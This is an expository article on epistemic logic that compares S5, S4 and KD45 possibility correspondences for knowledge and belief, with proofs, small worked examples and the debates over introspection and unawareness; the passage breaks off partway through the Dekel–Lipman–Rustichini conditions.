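# Knowledge and belief correspondences: how S5 and KD45 change what agents can commonly know

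## States, events and what an agent considers possible

Epistemic logic is the formal study of knowledge and belief. It began in philosophy, and economists and computer scientists later adopted it because traders in a market and machines on a network act partly on what they take the others to know. Most of the work uses a little set theory. A modeller lists the possible states of the world and records, for each state, which states an agent could not rule out if that state were the actual one. This record is enough to compute what the agent knows or believes about the world and about other agents.

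In *Recent results on belief, knowledge and the epistemic foundations of game theory*, Battigalli and Bonanno (1999) start from a set Ω of states, each a complete description of the world. An event is any set of states. Events represent propositions, so "It is raining" is the set of all states in which it rains. For events E and F, the complement of E is "not E", the intersection E ∩ F is "E and F", and E entails F when every state in E is also in F.

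A "complete" description of a state covers more than the physical facts. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) describes Bob, who is running late for a job interview with Alice and leaves a message asking a friend to warn her. Bob is equally late in two possible states, but Alice has heard about it in only one of them. A model of Bob's position needs both states because he cannot tell which one he is in.

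Agent i's possibility correspondence P_i assigns to each state ω the set P_i(ω) of states that the agent considers possible at ω. The subscript can be dropped when there is only one agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives an example in which Zoe can hear her yard but not see it. Her hen never stops clucking and her dog never barks. In the four states, the yard contains both animals, only the hen, only the dog, or neither. If the hen is there, Zoe hears clucking and considers only the first two states possible. If it isn't, she hears nothing and considers only the last two possible.

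Belief is then a matter of inclusion. Agent i believes E at ω when E holds at every state she considers possible there, and the set of all states at which she believes E is

B_i E = { ω ∈ Ω : P_i(ω) ⊆ E }.

B_i is the belief operator. For knowledge, the same formula defines the operator K_i. The two differ only in the conditions on P_i, because only knowledge has to be true. At both states with a hen, Zoe knows there is a hen. Whether she hears clucking or silence, she considers two states possible, and there is a dog in only one of them. Neither possibility set therefore lies inside the event "there is a dog", so she does not know at any state that there is a dog.

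### Reading beliefs off two states

Two states are enough to model an informed agent, an ignorant one and a mistaken one. Let Ω = {a, b}, with the earth round at a and flat at b, so that "the earth is flat" is the event {b}. The table gives the states at which each agent believes each of the four events.

| Event | Informed: P(a) = {a}, P(b) = {b} | Ignorant: P(a) = P(b) = {a, b} | Convinced: P(a) = P(b) = {b} |
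|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ (a contradiction) | ∅ | ∅ | ∅ |
| {a} (round) | {a} | ∅ | ∅ |
| {b} (flat) | {b} | ∅ | {a, b} |
| {a, b} (round or flat) | {a, b} | {a, b} | {a, b} |

To fill in a cell, we check whether the agent's possibility set at that state lies inside the event. The convinced agent is Battigalli and Bonanno's example. At state a, her possibility set is {b}, which lies inside "flat", so she believes the earth is flat. But the actual state is a, which is not in {b}, so she has ruled out the true state.

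B_i E is an event, so the operator can be applied to it again. For the convinced agent, B{b} is all of Ω, so BB{b} is also Ω, and at both states she believes that she believes the earth is flat. With a second agent j in the model, B_j B_i E is the event that j believes that i believes E, and the operators can be nested to any depth. Much of the formalism's appeal to game theorists is that it needs no extra machinery for beliefs about beliefs.

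### The same object in the logician's notation

Logicians usually use an accessibility relation R instead of P. They write aRb, and draw an arrow from a to b, when the agent at a considers b possible. R and P contain the same information, since aRb holds exactly when b ∈ P(a), and P(a) is the set of all states that an arrow from a reaches. An arrow from a to b and another from b to itself represent the convinced agent. A set of states with such a relation is a Kripke frame, named after the logician Saul Kripke. Battigalli and Bonanno call the pair of Ω and P a belief frame.

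Logicians start instead with a language, in which letters such as p stand for basic sentences and the operator □ means "the agent believes that". They then add a valuation, which assigns to each letter the states at which it is true. A frame together with its valuation is called a model. A sentence □φ is true at state a when φ is true at every state in P(a). If E is the set of states at which φ is true, then BE is the set of states at which □φ is true. A theorem about events therefore carries over to the sentences that express them.

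Battigalli and Bonanno work in the other direction, starting from the operator and recovering the correspondence. They count ω as possible at a whenever the agent at a does not believe "the state is not ω". For the convinced agent at a, this correctly gives {b}, since she believes that the state is not a and does not believe that it is not b. The two constructions are inverses, provided the operator has the properties that follow.

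### What every such operator has in common

Whatever P looks like, the operator built from it satisfies three conditions.

- Necessity: BΩ = Ω. The agent always believes Ω, because every possibility set lies inside Ω.
- Monotonicity: if E ⊆ F, then BE ⊆ BF. She believes whatever follows from her beliefs, because a possibility set inside E is also inside any larger event.
- Conjunction: B(E ∩ F) = BE ∩ BF, and likewise for any number of events, even infinitely many. She believes "E and F" exactly when she believes E and believes F.

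An agent can believe an "or" statement without believing either part. The ignorant agent believes that the earth is round or flat, but believes neither that it is round nor that it is flat, as we would expect of someone who is ignorant of its shape.

The conjunction property requires belief in this framework to be stricter than high probability. Suppose belief meant a probability of at least 99 per cent, and take a lottery in which exactly one of a thousand tickets will win. The agent would believe of each ticket that it will lose, so by conjunction she would have to believe that they all will, which she knows to be false. Battigalli and Bonanno note that where agents hold probabilities, one can read the possibility set as the support of the agent's distribution, which with finitely many states is the set of states to which she gives positive probability. On this reading, believing E means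 being certain of E.

The three conditions above hold whatever P is. Truth, consistency and an agent's insight into her own mind depend on the properties of P, so a modeller can impose them or leave them out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on epistemic logic notes that anyone who models knowledge with a Kripke model of any kind has already accepted that knowledge is closed under known implication.

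This heavy idealisation is called logical omniscience. As van Ditmarsch and colleagues observe, an agent who knows today's date and the rules of the calendar also knows what day of the week 26 July 5018 will be. She knows the prime factors of every number she is given, so much of cryptography would be useless against her. A theorem of arithmetic holds at every state, so the event it expresses is Ω, which every agent believes. All theorems therefore express the same event, and the framework cannot distinguish them.

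Jaakko Hintikka, the Finnish philosopher whose semantics created the problem of logical omniscience, offered two solutions, but Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, argues that both fail. Jago finds that a third solution, from Max Cresswell, can be amended to avoid some unwelcome consequences, but it then becomes a theory that treats knowledge as a relation to sentences, the kind of theory that proponents of possible worlds tend to criticise.

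Zoe's four states cover every combination of hen and dog, but the model also cannot represent her never having thought of dogs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) reports that some theorists hoped to capture such unawareness by weakening what agents know about their own ignorance, but that Eddie Dekel and colleagues showed in 1998 that standard models are unsuited to this.

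Van Ditmarsch and colleagues defend the idealisation with cases in which it does no harm. In one, two processors read three variables x, y and z, each 0 or 1. The first can read x and y, and the second can read y and z. A state is a triple such as 010, and at 010 the first processor's possibility set is {010, 011} and the second's is {010, 110}. Here "the processor knows that y = 1" is an outside observer's description of what the readable values determine, and it doesn't imply that the processor did any reasoning. The idealisation also helps in studying groups because it separates false belief from faulty reasoning. An agent in this framework who holds a false belief has excluded the actual state and reasoned flawlessly from there, so whatever goes wrong in her dealings with others comes from the false belief alone.

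### Hintikka, Lewis and Aumann

The apparatus has two sources, which developed largely separately. The first is philosophical. Medieval logicians already had rules for reasoning about knowledge, but the modern form dates from G. H. von Wright's work of 1951 and above all from Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). Hintikka proposed that a person knows something when it is true in every possible world compatible with what she knows. The possibility set is the set of those worlds. The book covered both knowledge and belief, so false belief was part of the subject from early on. Knuuttila's *Questions of epistemic logic in Hintikka* counts logical omniscience and the thesis that whoever knows something knows that she knows it among the book's most disputed themes, and traces how Hintikka revised his views under criticism.

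The other source is a problem about groups. When two people lose each other in a department store, each tries to go where she expects the other to go, which depends on where she thinks the other expects her to go, and so on. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis explained social conventions through such layers of expectation and introduced the term "common knowledge" for what supports them. The sociologist Morris Friedell published a mathematical treatment in the same year. Economists mostly learned the idea from Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), which defined it independently. Two people have common knowledge of an event if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. *Agreeing to Disagree* also proved that people who start from the same probabilities cannot have common knowledge that their probabilities now differ.

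Aumann's agents have information partitions. Each agent's possibility sets divide Ω into separate cells, as Zoe's do, and at every state she considers possible exactly the states in the cell she is in. The actual state is always among them, so she never knows anything false, but evidence can still mislead her. Bonanno and Nehring (1997) give an example in *Agreeing to Disagree*, a survey of the literature that Aumann's paper started. A scientist must decide which of seven candidate laws of nature is true. She gives a 75 per cent probability to a hypothesis that holds under four of them. An experiment narrows the candidates to three, including the true law, under which the hypothesis is false. Her probability for the hypothesis still rises to 86 per cent, so she becomes more confident in something false even though everything she knows is true.

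Unlike Aumann's, common knowledge in Lewis's sense may be false. Bozdag and Roy (2025), in *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity*, stress that despite its name it consists of layers of reasons to believe, not layers of knowledge, and that these reasons are grounded in some shared circumstance, such as an object in full view of everyone. Lewis came to regret the term, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on common knowledge quotes his later admission that "there is no assurance that it will be knowledge".

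An agent who is wrong about the world can also be wrong about what another agent knows. Suppose two of the agents from the table share a world. Agent 1 is convinced that the earth is flat, agent 2 is informed, and the actual state is a, where the earth is round. Agent 2 knows that the earth is round and that agent 1 is wrong. Agent 1 considers only b possible, and at b agent 2 knows that the earth is flat. So at a, agent 1 believes that agent 2 knows the earth to be flat, and any plan of agent 1's that relies on agent 2 will rest on that mistake. This cannot happen when the agents' possibilities form partitions.

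## How knowledge and belief correspondences differ, and the logics S5, S4 and KD45

In the two-state example with informed, ignorant and convinced agents, only the convinced agent is ever wrong about the shape of the earth. All three agents' belief operators have the same general properties, so the difference comes from the pattern of their possibility sets. Logicians classify these patterns by four conditions on P, each equivalent to an axiom about what the agent believes.

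| Axiom | For every event E | Condition on P, for all states a and b |
|---|---|---|
| D (consistency) | BE ⊆ ¬B¬E | Serial: P(a) is never empty |
| T (truth) | BE ⊆ E | Reflexive: a ∈ P(a) |
| 4 (positive introspection) | BE ⊆ BBE | Transitive: if b ∈ P(a), then P(b) ⊆ P(a) |
| 5 (negative introspection) | ¬BE ⊆ B¬BE | Euclidean: if b ∈ P(a), then P(a) ⊆ P(b) |

Here ¬E is the complement of E, and the axioms for knowledge are the same with K in place of B. A relation is Euclidean if, whenever a has arrows to both b and c, b has an arrow to c. The name recalls Euclid's principle that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other. Philosophers dispute whether real knowledge and belief obey these axioms, but the mathematical equivalences in the table hold either way.

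### Why each axiom matches its condition

Battigalli and Bonanno state these equivalences without proof, but the proofs are short. Most of them use the fact that P(a) is the strongest event the agent believes at a. She believes P(a) because it is a subset of itself, and it is the strongest because every event she believes at a contains it.

An agent's beliefs at a are consistent exactly when P(a) is nonempty. If the agent believes both E and ¬E at a, then P(a) lies inside both events, which have no state in common, so P(a) is empty. Conversely, an empty P(a) lies inside every event, so an agent who considers no state possible believes everything, including contradictions.

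For the truth axiom, suppose that a ∈ P(a) and that the agent believes E at a. Then P(a) ⊆ E, so a ∈ E and her belief is true. Conversely, if the axiom holds, it applies to the event P(a), which she believes at a. P(a) must then be true at a, so a ∈ P(a). This argument involves only the state a, so all of the agent's beliefs at a are correct exactly when a ∈ P(a). Battigalli and Bonanno use this to let correctness hold at some states and fail at others, while imposing consistency and both kinds of introspection at every state as part of rational belief.

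To derive positive introspection, suppose that P is transitive and that the agent believes E at a. For each b in P(a), P(b) ⊆ P(a) ⊆ E, so she believes E at b too. BE therefore holds throughout P(a), so she believes BE at a. Conversely, suppose that positive introspection holds. The agent believes P(a) at a, so she also believes at a that she believes it. She therefore believes P(a) at every b in P(a), which means that P(b) ⊆ P(a).

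Negative introspection holds exactly when P is Euclidean. Suppose first that P is Euclidean and that the agent does not believe E at a. Then some state c in P(a) lies outside E. For any b in P(a), the Euclidean condition puts c in P(b), so she does not believe E at b either. Hence at a she believes that she does not believe E. Conversely, suppose negative introspection holds. Let b and c be any two states in P(a), and let E be the event "the state is not c". She does not believe E at a, because c is in P(a). By negative introspection, at a she believes that she does not believe E, so she does not believe E at b. Since c is the only state outside E, c ∈ P(b). This holds for every c in P(a), so P(a) ⊆ P(b).

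All four equivalences require the axiom to hold for every event, not just the events that a particular language can describe. Suppose a language has only one basic sentence, p, which is true at both states of the flat-earth frame. Then no sentence built from p can distinguish the two states, so the agent believes only true sentences, even though P is not reflexive.

Neither kind of introspection implies the other. Let P(a) = {b} and P(b) = P(c) = {b, c}. This correspondence is Euclidean but not transitive. At a the agent is sure that the state is b, but at b she would be unsure whether it was b or c. So at a she believes that the state is b without believing that she believes it.

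### Truth and negative introspection give a partition

Logicians name most systems by their axioms. KD45 adds the axioms D, 4 and 5 to K, the minimal logic that every correspondence obeys. The letter K stands for Kripke, not knowledge. S4 and S5 are older names, from a list of systems by the logician C. I. Lewis (not the David Lewis who wrote *Convention*). S4 is K with T and 4, and S5 is K with T, 4 and 5.

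The correspondences that satisfy S5 are exactly Aumann's information partitions. To prove this, assume only that P is reflexive and Euclidean, and let b ∈ P(a).

1. The Euclidean condition gives P(a) ⊆ P(b).
2. By reflexivity a ∈ P(a), so by step 1 a ∈ P(b).
3. The Euclidean condition now applies with a and b exchanged, and gives P(b) ⊆ P(a).

So P(b) = P(a) whenever b ∈ P(a). If two possibility sets P(a) and P(c) share a state d, both equal P(d) and hence each other. Different possibility sets therefore never overlap, and since every state belongs to its own set, the sets together cover Ω. Conversely, if the possibility sets are the cells of a partition and each state lies in its own set, all four conditions hold.

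Transitivity was not assumed, but it follows from the conclusion. As van Ditmarsch and colleagues remark, this makes axiom 4 superfluous in S5. Axiom 4 can also be derived from T and 5 without mentioning P. By T, an agent who knows E does not know that she doesn't know it, so KE ⊆ ¬K¬KE. By 5, applied to the event ¬KE, she knows that she does not know ¬KE, so ¬K¬KE ⊆ K¬K¬KE. Axiom 5 also implies that if she does not know that she fails to know E, then she knows E, so ¬K¬KE ⊆ KE. By monotonicity K¬K¬KE ⊆ KKE, and therefore KE ⊆ KKE.

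### Truth and positive introspection do not

Reflexivity and transitivity together give only S4, and an S4 correspondence need not be a partition. The smallest example has two states:

P(a) = {a}, P(b) = {a, b}.

Each state lies in its own possibility set, so the agent never believes anything false. Transitivity also holds, since the only step to a different state is from b to a, and P(a) ⊆ P(b). But P(a) = {a} and P(b) = {a, b} overlap without being equal, because the agent considers a possible at b but rules out b at a.

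Negative introspection fails. The agent knows the event {a} only at a, so K{a} = {a} and ¬K{a} = {b}. No possibility set lies inside {b}, so K¬K{a} is empty. At b she does not know that the state is a, and does not know that she does not know it.

Suppose a light is on in state a and off in state b. An agent who sees the light knows that the state is a. When the light is off, an agent with negative introspection could reason that she would know if the state were a, that she does not know this, and that the state must therefore be b. The S4 agent does not reason this way, so she learns nothing when the light is off. Zoe, by contrast, treats silence from the yard as evidence that the hen is gone, and her possibility sets form a partition.

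Researchers have chosen among the logics according to the application. Halpern (2013), in *The Relationship Between Knowledge, Belief, and Certainty*, notes that researchers have used S5 to analyse distributed systems and synchronous digital machines, and that one used S4 for knowledge. They have used KD45 for the contents of a knowledge base, which need not be true.

### The shape of a KD45 correspondence

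KD45 has no truth axiom, but it still requires the possibility correspondence P to be serial, transitive and Euclidean. If b ∈ P(a), transitivity gives P(b) ⊆ P(a) and the Euclidean condition gives P(a) ⊆ P(b), so P(b) = P(a). The agent therefore has the same beliefs at every state she considers possible at a as she has at a itself.

We can divide Ω into cells by putting two states in the same cell when the agent has the same possibility set at both. Every state in P(a) has P(a) as its possibility set, so it belongs to the same cell as a, and P(a) is non-empty by seriality. Each cell therefore contains a non-empty set of states that the agent considers possible from anywhere in the cell, and it may also contain other states. The agent rules out these other states even when one of them is the actual state. Hellman (2013), in *Deludedly Agreeing to Agree*, calls them deluded.

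Conversely, if we divide Ω into cells in any way, choose a non-empty part of each, and let the agent at every state of a cell consider exactly the chosen part possible, the resulting correspondence is serial, transitive and Euclidean. In the flat-earth example, the two states form a single cell, the chosen part is {b}, and the agent is deluded at a.

Hellman describes how a faulty instrument could produce such a structure. There are nine states, and a trader named Bob receives one signal in states 1 to 3, a second in states 4 to 6 and a third in states 7 to 9. He feeds the signal into a box that is supposed to identify which group he is in. If the box worked, his possibility sets would form the partition {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9}. Unknown to him, the box is broken and outputs 4 to 6 for both of the first two signals. Bob's possibility set is then {4, 5, 6} at each of the first six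 states, so these states form one cell, in which 1, 2 and 3 are deluded. In states 7 to 9 the box works and Bob is not mistaken. The defect merges two of his original cells because his beliefs no longer depend on which of the first two signals he received.

One agent can be deluded at a state where another is not. *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (Bonanno, 2015) uses a model with five states and two players whose possibility sets are as follows.

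| | w1 | w2 | w3 | w4 | w5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | {w1} | {w2} | {w2} | {w5} | {w5} |
| Player 2 | {w1} | {w1} | {w4} | {w4} | {w5} |

A player is deluded at a state if the player's set in that state's column does not contain the state. Player 1 is deluded at w3 and w4, and player 2 at w2 and w3. Both are wrong at w3, where player 1 is sure the state is w2 and player 2 is sure it is w4. Neither is wrong at w1 or w5.

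### Adding truth to KD45

If P is also reflexive, every state lies in its own possibility set, so the chosen part of each cell is the whole cell and the correspondence is a partition. Adding axiom T to KD45 therefore gives S5. Axiom D becomes redundant, because P(a) contains a and so cannot be empty. A KD45 agent has full insight into her own beliefs, as an S5 agent does, but she may be wrong about the world because KD45 lacks T.

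Papai, Kautz and Stefankovic (2013), in *Reasoning Under the Principle of Maximum Entropy for Modal Logics*, represent a single agent's situation as a set of possible worlds, all connected to one another, together with the real world. In S5 the real world belongs to the set. In KD45 it may lie outside, with arrows from it to the worlds in the set but none back. If p is the only basic sentence, the agent can be sure of p, sure of its negation or unsure, and p can be true or false, so KD45 has six distinguishable situations. S5 excludes the two in which the agent is sure and wrong, leaving four. With two basic sentences, the formulas of Papai and colleagues give 60 situations for KD45 and 32 for S5.

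### A census of small correspondences

When there are two states, an agent's possibility set at each state can be any of three non-empty sets. This gives nine serial correspondences, which fit in one table.

| P(a) | P(b) | Reflexive and transitive (S4) | KD45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | {b} | yes | yes |
| {a, b} | {a, b} | yes | yes |
| {a} | {a, b} | yes | no |
| {a, b} | {b} | yes | no |
| {a} | {a} | no | yes |
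| {b} | {b} | no | yes |
| {b} | {a} | no | no |
| {b} | {a, b} | no | no |
| {a, b} | {a} | no | no |

Of the nine correspondences, four are reflexive and transitive, four are KD45, and the two that are both are the partitions. The same overlap holds for any number of states, because any correspondence that is both reflexive and Euclidean is a partition. The correspondences that are both S4 and KD45 are therefore exactly the S5 ones. Three of the nine belong to neither family, including the row with P(a) = {b} and P(b) = {a}, where the agent always believes that she is in the other state. At a she believes that the state is b, but she also believes that she believes it is a, so she is wrong about both the state and her own beliefs.

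With more states, KD45 correspondences are easy to count cell by cell, because a cell of k states has 2^k − 1 non-empty subsets to choose from. With three states, a single cell allows seven choices. There are three ways to split off one state from the other two, with three choices each, and one way to separate all three states, with one choice. This gives 7 + 9 + 1 = 17 correspondences. For larger numbers of states, the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) lists the number of partitions with a non-empty subset chosen in each cell (*A143405*) and the number of reflexive and transitive relations (*A000798*).

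| Number of states | Non-empty correspondences | S4 | KD45 | Partitions (S5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 343 | 29 | 17 | 5 |
| 4 | 50,625 | 355 | 89 | 15 |

There are as many KD45 correspondences as S4 ones on two states, but on ten states there are about 25 million KD45 correspondences and about 9 trillion S4 ones, compared with 115,975 partitions. A modeller who starts from partitions and gives up truth gains only the choice of a part of each cell, whereas giving up negative introspection lets possibility sets overlap and nest in many ways. The counts don't measure how important either departure is, but they help explain why KD45 models are often easier to work with than S4 models.

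### Believing oneself to be right

An agent at a deluded state has no way of finding out by reflection. Let b be any state in P(a). By the Euclidean condition P(a) ⊆ P(b), so b ∈ P(b), and b is not deluded. At b, then, whatever she believes is true. This holds at every state she considers possible, so at a she believes that if she believes E, then E is true. In symbols,

B(¬BE ∪ E) = Ω,

where ¬BE ∪ E is the event "BE implies E". She believes this of every event E and at every state, deluded or not. (Common belief in a group of KD45 agents has the same property.) The convinced agent at a considers only b possible, and at b the earth is flat and she is right to think so. Battigalli and Bonanno call the property of P behind this result secondary reflexivity: every state that the agent considers possible from somewhere is also possible from itself.

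Believing that one is right is weaker than knowing it, and a model can represent both by giving each agent two correspondences. Battigalli and Bonanno let K(a) be the cell of a partition, which represents the agent's information, and B(a) a KD45 possibility set. The first condition linking them, B(a) ⊆ K(a), means that the agent believes everything she knows. The second, that B(b) = B(a) whenever b ∈ K(a), means that she knows what she believes. For the flat-earth example, they take K(a) = K(b) = {a, b} and keep B(a) = B(b) = {b}. At a, she believes that the earth is flat and that she is right about it, but she does not know that she is right because her information does not exclude a.

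If this agent knew that her beliefs were correct, her knowledge and belief would coincide. Knowledge is true, so her beliefs would be correct at every state, and every state b would lie in B(b). If b is in K(a), then B(b) = B(a), so b would also lie in B(a). Then K(a) ⊆ B(a), and since B(a) ⊆ K(a), the two sets would be equal.

The same collapse follows from the assumption that whoever believes something believes that she knows it. Battigalli and Bonanno cite a 1978 work by Wolfgang Lenzen for this. At a, the agent believes the event B(a), so by the assumption she believes that she knows it. She therefore knows B(a) at every b in B(a), which means that K(b) ⊆ B(a). Since b also lies in K(a), K(b) = K(a), and so K(a) ⊆ B(a). An agent in this framework who is capable of error must therefore have some beliefs that she does not take to be knowledge. The flat-earther is an extreme case. She believes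 that the earth is flat, but there is no state at which she knows it. Since her lack of knowledge holds at every state, she also believes that she does not know it.

*A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024), which models agents who may be unaware of some possibilities, also keeps the two correspondences separate. An agent's knowledge depends on the true information she has received, while her belief is subjective in the same sense as a subjective probability.

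### Belief as probability one

Halpern makes the comparison with probability exact. He takes a finite or countably infinite set of states with a single probability distribution on it, and calls the agent certain of E when E has probability 1. Certainty is then belief with P(ω) equal to the support of the distribution at every ω. In the cell picture, Ω is one cell, the support is the chosen part, and the agent is deluded at the states of probability zero. Halpern proves that KD45 is exactly the logic of certainty. If every state has positive probability, the support is all of Ω and the logic is S5.

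It follows that the agent can have false beliefs only on a set of states to which she herself assigns probability zero. The flat-earther assigns probability 1 to state b, and so probability 0 to being wrong, but at state a she is wrong. An observer who assigns a positive probability to state a assigns the same probability to her being wrong.

In games and markets, an agent's probabilities usually depend on what she has observed. In the standard model, she has one distribution for each cell of her information partition, concentrated on that cell. The support of her distribution at ω, written P(ω), is a non-empty subset of the cell, so P is a KD45 correspondence. Hellman notes that every KD45 correspondence P on a finite Ω arises in this way. The uniform distribution on P(ω) has the required support.

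If the agent's distribution can vary from state to state without such restrictions, other logics result. In the S4 example, the agent could assign probability 1 to a when she is at a, and probability one half to each state when she is at b. The supports are then {a} and {a, b}, and at b she is uncertain about her own probabilities. Halpern shows that conditions on the supports can reproduce S4 and many other standard systems.

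With uncountably many states, certainty can differ from belief defined by a possibility set. If a number is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the agent is certain of each particular number that it will not come up, but she is also certain that some number will. So an agent can be certain of each of infinitely many events without being certain of their conjunction, whereas an agent who believes each of them, in the possibility-set sense, also believes their conjunction.

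### Soundness and completeness

The axioms describe what is true in a given frame, but they can also be used as the starting point of proofs. A derivation is a list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. These logics have two rules: from φ and "φ implies ψ" infer ψ, and from φ infer □φ. The second rule applies only to sentences already derived, so the agent believes every theorem but not necessarily every truth.

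A logic is sound for a class of models if every sentence derivable in it is true at every state of every model in the class, and complete if every sentence true at all those states is derivable. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues give the general theorem that adding any selection of D, T, 4 and 5 to the minimal logic produces a logic that is sound and complete for the models whose correspondences satisfy the matching conditions. The theorems of S5 are therefore exactly the sentences true at every state of every partitional model. The same relation holds between S4 and the reflexive and transitive models, and between KD45 and the serial, transitive and Euclidean models.

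Because these logics are sound, a single model can show that a sentence is not derivable. The flat-earth model satisfies KD45, but "if the agent believes p, then p" is false at a, so the sentence cannot be derived in KD45. Similarly, the correspondence P(a) = {a}, P(b) = {a, b} satisfies the axioms of S4 but violates negative introspection, so negative introspection does not follow from those axioms.

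Completeness is harder to prove. The usual proof builds a single model, the canonical model, out of sentences. Its states are the maximal consistent sets, which are consistent sets of sentences that become inconsistent if any other sentence is added. A state b is possible at a when b contains every φ for which a contains □φ. One then shows that a sentence is true at a state exactly when it belongs to that state. If φ has no derivation, its negation is consistent and so belongs to some maximal consistent set, where φ is false. The axioms ensure that the possibility relation has the required properties. Given T, for example, a state that contains □φ also contains φ, so every state is possible at itself.

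Halpern uses these ideas to show that, for a single agent, φ is a theorem of S5 exactly when □φ is a theorem of KD45. Suppose φ is a theorem of S5. In any KD45 model, the states in P(a) form a partitional model with a single cell, so φ is true at all of them and the agent at a believes it. Now suppose φ is not a theorem of S5. By completeness, it is false at some state of a partitional model. That model is also a KD45 model, and the agent at that state considers the state possible, so she does not believe φ. A KD45 agent therefore believes every theorem of S5, including the truth axiom, even at states where that axiom fails.

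With only one agent, nested operators add nothing in S5 or KD45. All states in P(a) share the same possibility set, so the agent believes E at all of them or at none. Hence BBE = BE and B¬BE = ¬BE. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues report that every one-agent sentence of S5 is equivalent to one without nested operators, and Halpern notes the same for KD45. Testing whether some model makes a given sentence true is then NP-complete in both logics, as hard as the same problem for propositional logic. For S4 it is PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists generally believe to be harder. With a second agent, KD45 and S5 become PSPACE-complete too, because an agent's beliefs about another's beliefs do not reduce to her beliefs about the world.

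## Arguments over truth and introspection

Hardly anyone disputes T, the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. Aucher (2014), in *Principles of Knowledge, Belief and Conditional Belief*, reviews the axioms that logicians have proposed since Hintikka and finds no serious attack on it. A modeller who drops T is usually modelling belief instead of knowledge. T implies more when there are several agents, because each must also be right about what the others know. The two introspection axioms are much more controversial, and so is the question of how to combine knowledge and belief in one agent.

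### The signal that does not come

The main argument for negative introspection uses the light example, where P(a) = {a} and P(b) = {a, b}. An agent who sees no light at b could work out that the state is not a. The argument relies on three premises about the agent.

1. She knows her own correspondence, that is, which states she would consider possible at each state.
2. At every state, she knows which states she does consider possible there.
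3. She draws the obvious conclusions.

If all three hold, her possibility set at b should have been {b}. In *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, Dekel and Gul argue more generally that an agent who thought she had a non-partitional correspondence would refine it into a partition. Her refined set at ω contains the states at which her original possibility set would be the same as at ω, and these sets always form a partition.

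The argument does not support the truth axiom. It rules out only states at which the agent's possibility set would have been different, and a KD45 agent considers no such states possible.

Anyone who wants to keep the S4 agent has to deny one of the three premises. Geanakoplos (2021), in *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus*, which economists had been discussing since 1989, denies that people know their own correspondences. He takes his motto from a story in which Sherlock Holmes draws a conclusion from a dog that did nothing in the night. Geanakoplos thinks most people in an economy are more like Dr Watson. They pursue their goals sensibly, but they take signals at face value and often don't notice when nothing happens. He interprets the correspondence P(a) = {a}, P(b) = {a, b} in several ways.

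- At a the ozone layer is disintegrating and gives off gamma rays, which surprise scientists into investigating. At b there are no rays, but nobody had thought to look for any, so nobody notices their absence.
- At a a proposition is true and the agent finds a proof. At b it is false and she finds none, but lacking a proof is not the same as having a disproof.
- At a the agent's horse is winning and she takes this in. At b the horse is losing and she cannot face the news.

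Geanakoplos agrees that an agent aware of such errors would correct them and end up with a partition. The disagreement is about whether real people are aware of them and how much follows if they aren't.

Dekel and Gul observe that a mathematician who has not proved Fermat's last theorem knows that he has no proof of it. He lacks only a proof that no proof exists, and they see no reason for decision theory to study that kind of knowledge. The two-state model also leaves out a state. If a proposition can be true without the agent having a proof, there are three possibilities: true and proved, true and unproved, and false. An agent who can tell whether she has a proof then has a partition with the last two states in one cell.

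Dekel and Gul similarly redescribe the ozone case, using four states that record whether there are gamma rays and whether the layer is disintegrating. The scientist observes only whether there are rays, so her possibility sets form a partition. The layer never disintegrates without emitting rays, but she reasons as if this had positive probability, so when there are no rays she is still unsure whether it is disintegrating. In this model she has perfect introspection but the wrong probabilities, and the non-partitional correspondence is shorthand for the larger model.

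Dekel and Gul are more sympathetic to the case of ignored news. Geanakoplos gives a fuller version, in which two reports can each be good or bad and an agent remembers only the good ones. If both are good, she knows it. If only one is good, she knows that one but not the other. If both are bad, she considers all four combinations possible. Her correspondence is reflexive and transitive, but it is not a partition because the sets {GG, GB} and {GG, BG} overlap. Dekel and Gul's example is a jury that has to ignore a defendant's decision not to testify. A correspondence that violates 5 may describe how such jurors decide in court, but it does not follow that they ignore silence elsewhere, or that a theorem about all correspondences with T and 4 but without 5 describes anybody.

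Forgetting is an even weaker argument for S4. If what an agent forgets can depend on the state in any way, then any reflexive correspondence can result, including many that violate 4 as well as 5. Dekel and Gul also find it odd that each player in a game would have to know the other players' correspondences but not her own. Their replies show that a modeller who drops 5 should say which mistake the agents are making and why that mistake leaves 4 intact, but they do not refute Geanakoplos's examples, some of which seem true to life.

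### Failing to think of something

The most common argument against negative introspection is that agents can be unaware of a possibility. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, give the example of a man who signs a contract to build a house without foreseeing that city regulations might forbid the driveway where he wants it. He doesn't know that they forbid it, but if the possibility never crossed his mind, it seems absurd to say he knows that he doesn't know.

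This looks like a reason to use a correspondence that violates 5. Dekel and colleagues test the idea on Watson. At a there is a human intruder and the dog barks. At b there is a canine intruder and the cat howls. At c there is no intruder and both animals are quiet, which Watson doesn't notice. His possibility sets are

P(a) = {a}, P(b) = {b}, P(c) = {a, b, c}.

At c Watson does not know {a}, does not know that he does not know it, and so on at every level, so he seems to be unaware of the human intruder. This happens only at c, so "Watson is unaware of {a}" is the event {c}. He does not know {c} at any state, so "Watson does not know {c}" is true everywhere, and he always knows an event that is true everywhere. He therefore knows that he does not know {c}, which makes him aware of {c}. At c, then, Watson is unaware of the human intruder but aware of being unaware of it.

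Dekel and colleagues prove that no possibility correspondence can avoid this kind of problem. Let U(E) be the set of states at which the agent is unaware of E. They impose three conditions.

- An agent who is unaware of E neither knows E nor knows that she does not know it.
- She never knows, of a particular event, that she is unaware of it, so KU(E) = ∅.
- If she is unaware of E, she is also unaware of being unaware of it, so U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)).

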